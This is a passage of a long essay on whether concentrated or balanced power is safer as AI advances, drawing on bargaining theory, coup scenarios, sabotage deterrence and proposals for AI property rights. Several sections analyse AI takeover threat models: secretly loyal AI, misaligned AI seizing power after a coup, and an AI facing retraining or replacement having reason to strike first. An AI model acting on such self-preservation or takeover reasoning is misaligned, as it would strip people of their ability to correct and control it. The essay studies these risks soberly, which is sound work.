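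Wohlforth's side of the argument has become harder to defend since 2012. Wars in Ukraine and Ethiopia made 2022 the deadliest year for armed conflict since 1994. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Stephen Brooks (2023), who had earlier written a book on American primacy with Wohlforth, still placed the United States safely above China. One could argue that American dominance was already over by 2022, but if Brooks is right, that year's wars took place in a unipolar world.

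None of this is evidence about a decisive strategic advantage. Monteiro listed eight other countries whose nuclear weapons could deter the United States, and he excluded from his theory any state strong enough to control how all the others behave abroad.

### How an expected shift in power can cause war

The prospect of a lead can be dangerous before anyone has one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each side hides its strength and bluffs. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise now to restrain itself once it is stronger.

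Suppose a rising state and a declining state share a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed province. They value next period's prize at 0.9 times this period's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. The winner of a war keeps all of it from then on, and war costs the declining state 1. In peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole of this period's prize now. Once it has grown stronger, it will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting.

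| | Chance of victory falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | Chance of victory stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **War now** | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| **Peace, at most** | 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) = 4.6 | 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 1) = 8.2 |

A state whose chance is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore does better to attack, although it would accept a guaranteed share worth slightly more than 5 in total. The rising state would promise that share, because war would hurt it too. But it would have no reason to keep the promise later, and the declining state knows this.

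If a state's chance of victory stays at p, war is worth 10p − 1 and peace can be worth up to 9p + 0.1. War is better only if p is greater than 1.1, which is impossible. So in this model, a stable imbalance never causes war, however large.

Even without a war, the weaker side can end up with nothing. If the prize is worth 10, a state with a 10% chance of victory and a war cost of 1 can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from fighting, so the stronger state can take the entire prize without a war. The model predicts whether states fight but doesn't cover how the stronger one treats people who have given in.

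Whether the declining state attacks also depends on which state keeps the savings from avoiding war. In the example, as in Fearon's model, the risen state keeps them all. Powell's general condition instead uses the most that the risen state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could win by fighting. If war costs the risen state 1 as well, it could win 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which leaves 6 for the declining state. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the declining state, so it has no reason to attack. A credible offer could prevent war unless the declining state's chance of victory fell from 0.6 to below about 0.34.

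Powell's condition becomes simpler if states care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, war follows when the shift in the chance of victory is greater than d/(1 − d). A war that destroys 10% requires a shift of more than 11 percentage points, and one that destroys 20% requires more than 25. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough. This may be one reason nuclear powers have tolerated each other's growth.

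According to Powell, the same mechanism can cause war when striking first gives a large advantage, or when a concession itself strengthens the other side. As an example of the second case, Fearon cites Finland's refusal in 1939 to give Stalin a few small islands. The Finns feared that he would use them to demand more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

Fearon also applied his argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear made them more willing to risk war if it did not. Fearon did not think this fear alone caused the First World War.

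From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the declining state, since its nuclear monopoly was bound to end. It didn't attack, which is consistent with the theory, because the theory predicts war only if the expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of fighting. Officials expected an attack to bring a long war in Europe, and the United States would still be very strong after the Soviet Union had a bomb.

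Superintelligence could bring a much larger shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states that race to build it. Its author thinks that a country that develops superintelligence alone is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then enforce its earlier promises, so its rivals might rationally attack, or at least sabotage, its project while they still could. Hidden information would add to the danger, because satellites can show a data centre's size but not how capable its AI is.

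Suppose, using the numbers above, that a rival's superintelligence would reduce a state's chance of victory to zero. Even under Powell's more generous condition, the rival could credibly offer it only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in total. A state with more than a 29% chance of winning today would do better to fight. This result assumes that war would inflict a loss on each side of only 1 out of a possible 10. Against a country with nuclear weapons, the loss could be greater than the whole prize, and attacking would make sense only for a government that expected something as bad as a nuclear war if it waited.

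### From states to AI systems

These cases are most relevant to governments and companies that use AI to gain power over others. People would still decide how to use the advantage, with the same range of motives as Truman and Leopold. But AI could free them from depending on other people. Truman needed soldiers who were willing to stay abroad, and Leopold needed thousands of armed men to enforce his quotas. A ruler whose soldiers and workers were obedient machines would not have to worry about mutinies, strikes or troops who wanted to go home. The historical record may therefore make such a ruler look safer than they would be.

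The record is a much poorer guide to an AI that acts for itself. Some of the explanations for American restraint, such as public opinion and moral revulsion, would apply to a machine only if its builders had managed to make it care about people. An AI might also lack some human motives for conquest, such as revenge and national pride. Nobody can infer from past rulers how often AI systems would abuse overwhelming power, because nobody knows whether those systems would resemble the rulers in the ways that matter.

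Fearon's reasoning applies to AI more easily, since it assumes only that each side has aims and compares what it can get by fighting or by waiting. An AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it is in the position of a declining state, with little to lose by acting. People who expect an AI to become much more capable than they are would be in the same position, with a reason to shut it down early even if it had done nothing wrong. A sincere promise from the AI to behave well would not remove that reason unless they could check it.

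## Is the world safer when several actors hold comparable power?

King Leopold could treat the Congo as he did because almost nobody could hold him accountable. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay, the physicist and novelist David Brin argued that the greatest innovations of modern civilisation depend on people being able to hold one another accountable. He named science, justice, democracy and free markets, and said all four need information to flow openly. Scientists look for mistakes in their rivals' work, voters dismiss governments, and customers leave firms that cheat them. These checks fail once someone is strong enough to silence critics.

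This is an argument for a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power, but Brin did not want everybody to have the power to destroy. He warned that weapons of mass destruction were spreading among nations, groups and individuals, and thought humanity was doomed unless its wisdom grew quickly too. He expected either some kind of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a traditional society that discourages exploration. Vinge replied that a singularity might itself destroy humanity as a side effect.

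The institutions Brin admired also have courts and police behind them, which deter a scientist who loses an argument from using force against her critic. Rival states have no such authority above them, so comparable power lets each resist the others without making any of them accountable.

### How a small group could seize power

The most detailed recent case against concentration is about power within a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

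- **Open loyalty.** The head of a government or company replaces people with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody builds AI systems that appear to follow the law but secretly serve him. If they help to design later systems, they could pass this loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI far better than anyone else's and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons.

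A group with one or more of these advantages could take power by several routes.

| Route | What the group does | Whose refusal no longer matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Military coup** | Takes control of the country's existing forces, through loyal AI systems or by hacking | Soldiers |
| **Privately built force** | Builds enough drones or robots to defeat the country's own army | Recruits and arms makers |
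| **Gradual takeover from inside** | Wins or holds office legally, then removes the checks on its power one by one | Officials |

A balance between countries would not prevent any of this. Two equally strong states could both become dictatorships, and their ability to deter each other would not protect their own citizens. A company that sold both armies AI secretly loyal to the company might even end up controlling them both, which would destroy the balance.

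One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* thought that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to rely on AI to seize control, and could not easily use people to oversee it. However, if the AI then handed power to the plotters as instructed, that would be evidence that it was obedient. A coup could therefore leave its own leaders without power, and the public would lose whether the plotters or the AI ended up in control.

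Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and armies may be slow to trust machines with weapons. The argument is strongest when a government automates its forces before deciding whose orders they should refuse.

### How lock-in makes mistakes permanent

Bad rulers have usually been temporary. They die, their officials change sides, their people rebel, or a foreign country defeats them. Comparison with other countries also exposes mistakes. From the 1930s, the Soviet government backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and biologists who disagreed lost their jobs or their lives. Genetics continued to advance elsewhere, and Soviet scientists could see the progress they were missing. Lysenko fell from favour in the mid-1960s. If one government had ruled the whole world, there might have been no working geneticists left to prove him wrong.

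Lock-in would remove these means of correction. In a 2022 paper, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals almost indefinitely. Software can keep exact copies of those goals in many places and check them for errors, and it need not age or give way to a successor with different goals. If the institution also had unrivalled power, no outsider could remove it.

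If each generation has a 30% chance of reversing a bad decision, the decision has only a 3% chance of lasting ten generations (0.7¹⁰). If AI enforcement cuts the chance of reversal to 0.1% per generation, the decision has a 99% chance of lasting that long. Even a well-meaning leader who misjudged which beings can suffer, or what makes a life go well, could impose that error on everyone who came later.

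A singleton could avoid lock-in by keeping its rules open to change. A multipolar world can suffer lock-in too, because rivals might permanently commit themselves to practices none of them likes. But in a multipolar world a mistake usually has to spread before it affects everybody, and those who have not yet made it can see the results.

### Arms races and spreading weapons

Close rivals have more reason to take risks than a leader with years to spare. Vinge imagined an arms race between two states that is dangerous because either could still come first. He agreed with Sandberg that even the use of weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress, but he considered a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments.

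This story holds only if the two states are nearly level in development, the takeoff is fast, and both believe that coming first means final victory. A country ten years ahead would have time to be careful, and in a takeoff lasting decades, coming second would not be fatal. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, which supports the first condition.

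Even without a race, comparable power becomes more dangerous as more people acquire it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. For example, he imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

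Such a discovery would be disastrous because of what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would want to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition.

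The risk depends heavily on how many actors have access to the weapon. Suppose each holder has a one in 10,000 chance per year of using it. The chance that somebody uses it within a century is then about 5% with five holders and more than 99.9% with a thousand. A balance among five governments can therefore be fairly safe, while one among a thousand groups would almost certainly fail.

Bostrom also described the danger of a "safe first strike", which can arise between just two powers. If each of two countries can destroy the other's weapons by attacking first, each has a reason to attack before the other does. Equal strength makes this worse, because neither can feel secure by waiting.

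Bostrom's two general remedies are policing that could stop almost anybody from committing a destructive act, and a world authority that could settle conflicts between states. Both concentrate power and could give a small group the tools it needs for a coup. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, or that it would justify building these institutions now. He defined "devastation" as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so survivors might rebuild after many such disasters.

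### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes a much slower way for comparable actors to waste the future. In his model, independent groups of colonists spread through space. Those at the frontier descend from the colonists who moved on fastest, so after many rounds of settlement, they put nearly everything they find into sending out more ships.

Suppose one lineage of colonists stops to build lasting settlements and so advances at 40% of the speed of light, while another uses up each place it reaches and advances at 50%. After 1,000 years, the faster lineage is 100 light years ahead. Wherever the slower one arrives, the faster one has already taken what it could use. The colonists might all prefer a slower expansion that left more behind, but any group that slowed down alone would lose its place at the frontier.

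A single authority could prevent this by limiting how fast anyone expanded. Rivals could also prevent it by enforcing one another's property rights. Those who reached the frontier first would be hard to catch, so the rules would have to be in place before they left. The loss would not threaten anyone alive today, so this argument for central control matters mainly to people who care a great deal about the distant future.

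### Losing influence without any seizure of power

Competition could also cause people to lose their influence over their own societies much sooner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI system attacks anyone and each one does what its users ask.

They begin by explaining why economies and governments mostly serve people now. People influence them explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and institutions also need people to function. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money because their work is useful, and companies then make what those people want to buy.

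If AI becomes better and cheaper at most work, this arrangement weakens step by step:

1. Firms that keep close human control over decisions lose business to firms that delegate them to AI.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so workers have less influence as employees and as customers.
3. Governments get most of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.
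4. AI systems replace police and soldiers, who could have refused to act against the public.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens because they can fund themselves with oil revenue. They expect a similar change in culture. Until now, harmful ideologies could spread only through living people, which limited how much they could harm those people. That limit disappears if AI systems can spread ideas among themselves.

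A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that states, markets and culture would keep one another in check. For example, companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could bring them more profits.

People might remain comfortable throughout, rich but with little say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy. If incomes tripled but the price of necessities rose fivefold, people could buy only 60% as many necessities as before. This could happen even while total economic output was growing rapidly.

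The likelihood of this remains a matter of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand the earth over to AI and die out as a result, but they offer no calculation to support such a high figure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If voters who had lost their jobs could force a halt while they still had influence, the later steps would not follow.

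Governments also look after people for reasons other than their economic usefulness. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves, which puts pensioners in a much stronger position than a whole population whose work nobody needs.

Competition makes the problem harder. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and others (2024), who argue that in competitive conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A country that taxed AI heavily or insisted on human officials might fall behind one that did neither, so limits would need international agreement. A ruler without rivals would still be tempted to replace people, because doing so would make administration cheaper and police more obedient, but could stop the process without losing ground to anyone.

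### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

Power remains balanced among several actors only if none pulls far ahead of the others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would prevent this by sabotage. A state that saw a rival about to gain control of the world through superintelligence would disable the rival's project first. Knowing this should deter each side from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

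Sabotage would begin with hidden interference in a model's training. If that failed, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to announce these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres to avoid mistakes.

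Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argued that AI projects are easy to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide underground, their chips come through fragile supply chains, and most laboratories have poor security. Unlike nuclear deterrence, deterrence by sabotage doesn't depend on retaliating after an attack, so the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that a decisive lead was likely, because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a state that fully automated its AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

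That answer also gives them their main red line, the point at which rivals would turn to sabotage. A state would cross it by setting thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the organisation that began as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, because the resulting weapons might follow before rivals could react. A state could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most forecasters expect the process to take months or years, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response, and nobody has shut down its power grid. But an attacker would gain very little from a blackout, whereas superintelligence might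 bring control of the world, so states would have more reason to test a vague limit on AI.

Even a clear threshold is useless if rivals can't tell when a state has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that computing power, chips and data centres may be unreliable measures of a rival's progress, and that new algorithms could be just as important to track. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and their spying could help their own country copy what they found.

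A small calculation shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose a rival crosses the line in 5% of years, spies detect it in 80% of those years, and they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years.

- Chance of a correct alarm in any year: 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%
- Chance of a false alarm: 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%

Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct. A government that acted on every alarm would attack harmless projects more than twice as often as dangerous ones. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects that trigger an alarm to 1%, about 81% of alarms would be correct. Deterrence therefore works much better with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

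The threatened damage must also be large enough to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they pointed out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. Such a state may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. If domination is worth 100 to it and sabotage works 90% of the time, carrying on is still worth 10 on average. To deter it, rivals would have to inflict additional damage worth more than 10, for example by attacking targets unrelated to AI.

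MIRI doubts that sabotage could even reach 90%, because developers can restart from a saved copy of a model and spread their hardware across many sites. In the war games described in *Refining MAIM*, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped development. The weaker sabotage is, the more a state has to threaten wider attacks, so deterrence could lead to war.

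Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their plan. That is a fair point about false alarms and surprise breakthroughs, since frightened states might attack even without the plan. They also say that deterrence only has to delay the race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. But the plan depends on open threats making an attack less likely, and neither point shows that they would.

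MIRI would keep the threat but draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Rivals would get more warning, but countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Some RAND researchers prefer other ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if projects remain vulnerable. Rivals could also find it hard to tell whether a country that protects its data centres is trying to make an attack pointless or preparing to break out.

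### Comparing the two worlds with numbers

Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe in either world, but invented figures can show what the choice depends on. In the concentrated world, let the chance that the leader is malign be 20% and the chance that its AI is misaligned 15%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.8 × 0.85) = 32%. Let the chance that nothing stops the malign leader or misaligned AI be 60%. The chance of catastrophe is then

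0.32 × 0.6 = 19%

In the balanced world, let the chance of a catastrophic war be 10%, of a catastrophic accident 8%, and of a catastrophic erosion of human influence 12%. If these are also independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.9 × 0.92 × 0.88) = 27%

On these figures, the concentrated world is safer. Now change only the chance that nothing stops a malign leader or misaligned AI.

| Chance that nothing stops it | Concentrated world | Balanced world |
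|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 19% | 27% |
| **85%** | 27% | 27% |
| **90%** | 29% | 27% |

Above about 85%, the balanced world becomes safer. Two people could therefore agree about the character of leaders, the reliability of AI and the danger of war, but still prefer different worlds because only one of them thinks somebody could still restrain the leading actor. An actor that is far ahead but depends on voters, courts and human soldiers may belong in the top row. One with an obedient AI army and no rivals belongs in the bottom row or below it. Whether concentration is safer depends on how complete it is, as well as on who holds the power.

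These figures also assume that the dangers are independent, but a leader who uses AI to stage a coup may make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, so those two dangers may tend to occur together. The risk in the first version of the concentrated world would fall to 12% if they overlapped completely and rise to 21% if they never overlapped. In the balanced world, the corresponding range is 12% to 30%. These ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the two worlds could change even if everyone agreed on the chance of each danger.

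The comparison also leaves out the risk of moving from one world to the other. Hanson feared that creating a singleton might require a war. If moving to the concentrated world carried a 10% chance of a catastrophic war, the total risk of that choice would rise from 19% to 27%, the same as the risk of keeping the balance.

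## What could restrain an actor that is far ahead?

A restraint on an actor that is far ahead is useful only if it still works once the actor is strong enough to resist enforcement. Most ordinary restraints fail this test. A court can fine a company because police officers will enforce the judgment, but a company whose robots could defeat the police would pay only if it wanted to. A restraint might last if the actor still needs something that others can withhold, if others can still seriously harm it, if it doesn't want to break the restraint, or if it can't act without people who would refuse to help.

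All of these restraints are easier to arrange before anyone is ahead. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of getting all the benefits of superintelligence. Each values all the benefits at 100 and half of them at 80, because the first trillion dollars does more good than the second. Beforehand, an agreement to share is worth 80 to each country and the gamble is worth only 50, so both should sign. Once one country is ahead, it would lose 20 by sharing, so it would refuse to sign. It would also want to break an agreement it had already signed, so an early agreement needs a way to hold the winner to it.

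Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculated how much leverage people would need over an AI that did not care about them. Let x be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let d be the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help, and c the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce. The AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

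d + c > x

Suppose x is 10%. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without people has a reason to accept such a deal, though it may give them less if it bargains hard. If d falls to 5% and c to 3%, no such deal is possible. People's leverage can shrink even if their weapons stay as powerful, because damage that destroys 30% of one AI's output would destroy only 3% of the output of an AI that produces ten times as much. Mohseni assumes, but does not try to prove, that AI will come to need people less. If that is right, people should get commitments from AI while they can still halt its development, since any later terms would reflect its greater power.

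### Law among unequal minds

In 2009, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing good laws with future robots than about sharing values with them. Someone choosing a country to retire to, he wrote, would look for low prices and safety from theft, and would hardly care how its residents answered a values survey. People with few skills left to sell to robots would be like retirees, living on what they own.

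Hanson's readers asked why robots would not kill everybody. He replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that most people today could gang up on a small group, such as retirees, and take what it has. They don't, partly because an attack would be hard to organise and everyone else would fear being next. A well-integrated group would also hear about the plan early and have friends to defend it. He therefore wanted robots to use the same institutions as people to live, work, borrow and sell, and to become more powerful gradually.

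Hanson's argument, like his similar one of 2008, offers little protection against a single AI that suddenly gets far ahead, because such an AI needs no accomplices. He acknowledged in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that some fears would remain even if peace held, such as the fear that the rich will outbid everyone else. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that deeply wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that only traded with them.

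Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with property of their own would protect everyone's property for fear of losing theirs next. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he pointed out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion. But people in every state would then have less reason to work and invest.

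The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, and productive AIs would still feel safe. Assadi replied that productive AIs have a reason to protect the unproductive, because they will eventually become obsolete themselves as better AIs appear. This reply depends on continued progress. It fails if the AIs expect to upgrade themselves, or if a dominant AI controls all further research and so does not have to fear a successor. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he has a commercial interest in continued AI development.

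### Contracts between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) proposed that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not AIs deserve rights for their own sake.

Under present law, an AI belongs to its developer. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first, like a state that fears its rival's growing power. Salib and Goldstein considered three simpler remedies and rejected them all:

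- **Threats of punishment** add little, because the AI already expects its developer to switch it off.
- **A right not to be switched off** isn't credible, because people would gain by withdrawing it later.
- **A peace treaty** would be unenforceable, because a successful betrayal would leave nobody to sue.

Small trades are more promising. People might give an AI computing power in return for a new medicine, and both would gain. A war would prevent all future trades and destroy much of what the two sides own. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each would get 40% of the original total on average by fighting.

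Their example can be extended. Suppose the AI has half the resources in peace. Let p be its chance of winning a war and g its gain from trade, as a percentage of all resources. The AI does better to attack if

80p > 50 + g

Without trade, the AI attacks if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. If trade is worth 20, the threshold rises to 87.5%, and if trade is worth 30 or more, the AI never attacks. But an overwhelmingly strong AI might win without destroying anything. Victory would then be worth 100, and trade would have to be worth at least 50 to prevent an attack.

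Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI with nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. An AI short of chips might still hire people to look after its computers, because people don't need AI chips to live. But if it were short of energy instead, it would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

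Rights could also help an AI become that powerful by letting it buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, because the violation might do no immediate harm. People could also prepare a system to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

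Only someone stronger than the AI can enforce these duties, which is one reason to grant the rights early. Granting them early is also a credible sign of good intentions, because people give up the chance to exploit AIs that are too weak to resist. The main risk is that the rights might be hard to withdraw later. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to override the rights after a frightening attack. That may be true, but an AI that knows this has less reason to trust them.

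*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes even stronger rights, under which AIs would permanently own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they run on. A superintelligence would have reason to keep to this arrangement partly because it would protect AIs from each other. Like Hanson's argument, this reason no longer applies if one AI has nothing to fear from the rest. Mohseni adds that if a law still binds after people have lost their leverage, something else must be enforcing it. That could be another AI, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself.

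### A purpose that rivals could share

An actor cannot outgrow a restraint that is part of what it wants, because more power only makes it better at getting what it wants. The difficulty is deciding what an AI should want. If each developer plans to build in its own values, they all have a reason to race or fight one another.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed giving AI an aim he called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI with this aim would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed, rather than simply obey its builders. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who understood his wish would give him box B.

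Yudkowsky proposed this partly to remove a motive for conflict. A devout believer and an atheist may each expect better-informed people to come round to their view. If both sincerely want what is best for humanity, they don't need to fight over whose present opinions the AI will serve. But the proposal offers nothing to a ruler who wants power for himself, and even altruists would need to trust that their rival had built what it promised.

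It is also very hard to specify. Builders would have to decide whether to count only living people, or also future people, animals and digital minds. Someone who learns the same facts in a different order might reach different conclusions, so a builder could favour his own views by choosing the order. If people still disagreed after this imagined learning, the AI would have little to act on. Nobody could easily check the result, because a shocking answer might come from either wisdom or a programming error. Yudkowsky considered letting one person inspect the outcome and veto it, but not change it. He later advised against giving this aim to the first powerful AI.

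The AI would also have to care strongly enough. In Mohseni's model, α is the weight the AI puts on human welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it puts on its own goal. Let κ be how much the AI could achieve towards its own goal with all the world's resources, and b how well off people were before AI. An AI that no longer needs people will leave them the share x only if

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

With x = 0.1 and b = 0.63, the minimum weight α is 61% when κ is 10 and 99.4% when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required weight keeps rising if the AI can always use more resources.

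As an AI's opportunities grow, they eventually outweigh any concern worth a fixed amount. Yudkowsky's point that a tiny amount of concern would be enough for an AI to leave the earth its sunlight is about a different kind of concern. He measured it as a fraction of everything else the AI could get, so it grows with the AI's opportunities.

### Sharing the gains

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinary profits it later makes. The amount depends on the size of those profits relative to the world economy.

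Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a company promises to pay out none of its first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of the next $900 billion and 20% of anything above $1 trillion. If it makes $5 trillion, it owes $9 billion plus $800 billion, or $809 billion. A company that sees a one in 1,000 chance of such a year would put the expected cost of the promise at about $800 million, so it might sign now to please its staff and the public.

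A windfall clause could make the race itself safer by reducing enmity between teams. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two fully hostile teams could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But the clause covers only money, so its signatory can still use its power in other ways. Courts can enforce it against a very rich company only while that company still has to obey them.

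Companies can also change such promises long before then. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything beyond that for its nonprofit parent. It abolished the cap when it reorganised in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won some conditions before they allowed the change.

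### Jointly governed projects

Governments could instead build powerful AI together, so that no country gets it first. The Baruch Plan proposed this kind of arrangement for atomic energy, but it failed because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, was more successful. The United States led in the technology and at first held most of the votes, but the permanent agreement of 1973 limited each member to 40% of them. The Americans gave up their majority because they wanted other countries' money, markets and ground stations.

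An AI project would be harder to share than Intelsat. A country can't dominate the world with a telephone satellite, and a member that left Intelsat could not take the whole network with it. But a government that hosted a joint AI project's data centre could send in soldiers and seize the model. Members could reduce this danger by spreading the hardware across several countries and requiring several governments to approve each important use, but they would have to do so before the model was powerful enough to be worth seizing.

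Joint control of chips would help for a related reason. In Mohseni's model, people who supply something the AI needs have no leverage if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Five countries that each made suitable chips would undercut one another unless they acted together. Acting together would give them leverage over the AI, but everyone else would depend on how those five countries used that leverage.

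### Precautions against a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommended safeguards against a small group using AI to seize power. AI systems should refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the head of the company that built them or the head of state. Military systems should follow the law and should not all be under one person's control. Developers should let several independent groups use their most powerful systems, so that no small group has sole access, and outside experts should check models for secret loyalties.

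An AI built to refuse illegal orders could replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse them. It could even restrain a ruler who had escaped every other check, as long as he could not act without that AI. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so the refusal needs its own protection, such as a requirement that several people approve any change to the model.

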